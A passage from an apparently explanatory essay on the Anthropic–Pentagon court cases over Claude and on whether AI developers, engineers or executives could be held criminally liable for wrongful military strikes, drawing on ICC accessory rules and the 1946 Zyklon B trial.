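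The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticism. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but noted that the Pentagon had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because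 it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court was deciding who is responsible for a death. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's limits, officers could still have used Claude to nominate or rank people for a strike, as long as a person approved it. Doubts about the model's reliability also apply to that use if the person approves the strike in 20 seconds. The limits were also only promises, and the California court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

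Lepora and Goodin's question about what a person should have known is therefore hard to answer for developers of a general-purpose model. Most of Anthropic's staff were making a product for writing, programming and many other uses, so they had barely joined a military plan in Kutz's sense. Those who built Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, and the executives who sold it knew much more. They could foresee that analysts would use it in target development, though probably not that a given strike would be wrong.

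### Could a court convict a programmer?

Bo raises two problems that would be especially serious when prosecuting a programmer. One is whether a programmer has carried out or contributed to an attack at all. The other is causation, because months and thousands of miles may separate the code from the deaths. Courts often deal with such gaps by asking what the defendant could foresee, but if nobody can explain why a model chose a target, it may be impossible to trace the death to a programmer's decision. A war crime must also be linked to an armed conflict, which is hard to show for code written in peacetime.

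Prosecutors would probably find it easier to treat a programmer as an accessory. But one of the main rules in the International Criminal Court's statute covers only people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. An engineer who wanted the software to find fighters had no such purpose, even if she knew it made mistakes. Another rule, which the court used to convict Katanga, covers people who knowingly help a group with a criminal purpose. It could apply to an engineer who keeps adjusting a system after learning that officers use it to attack civilians deliberately.

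Courts have convicted suppliers before. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied Zyklon B, the poison gas used at Auschwitz. It convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, who both knew what the gas was for, and they were hanged. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician. The court's legal adviser had said that even if Drosihn knew, he would not be guilty unless he could have influenced or prevented the supply.

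The murders at Auschwitz were plainly crimes, but most targeting software has lawful uses, so a prosecutor today would find it much harder to prove that a defendant knew about a crime. If a similar case did come to trial, an executive who could have ended the contract would be at greater legal risk than an engineer who could only resign.
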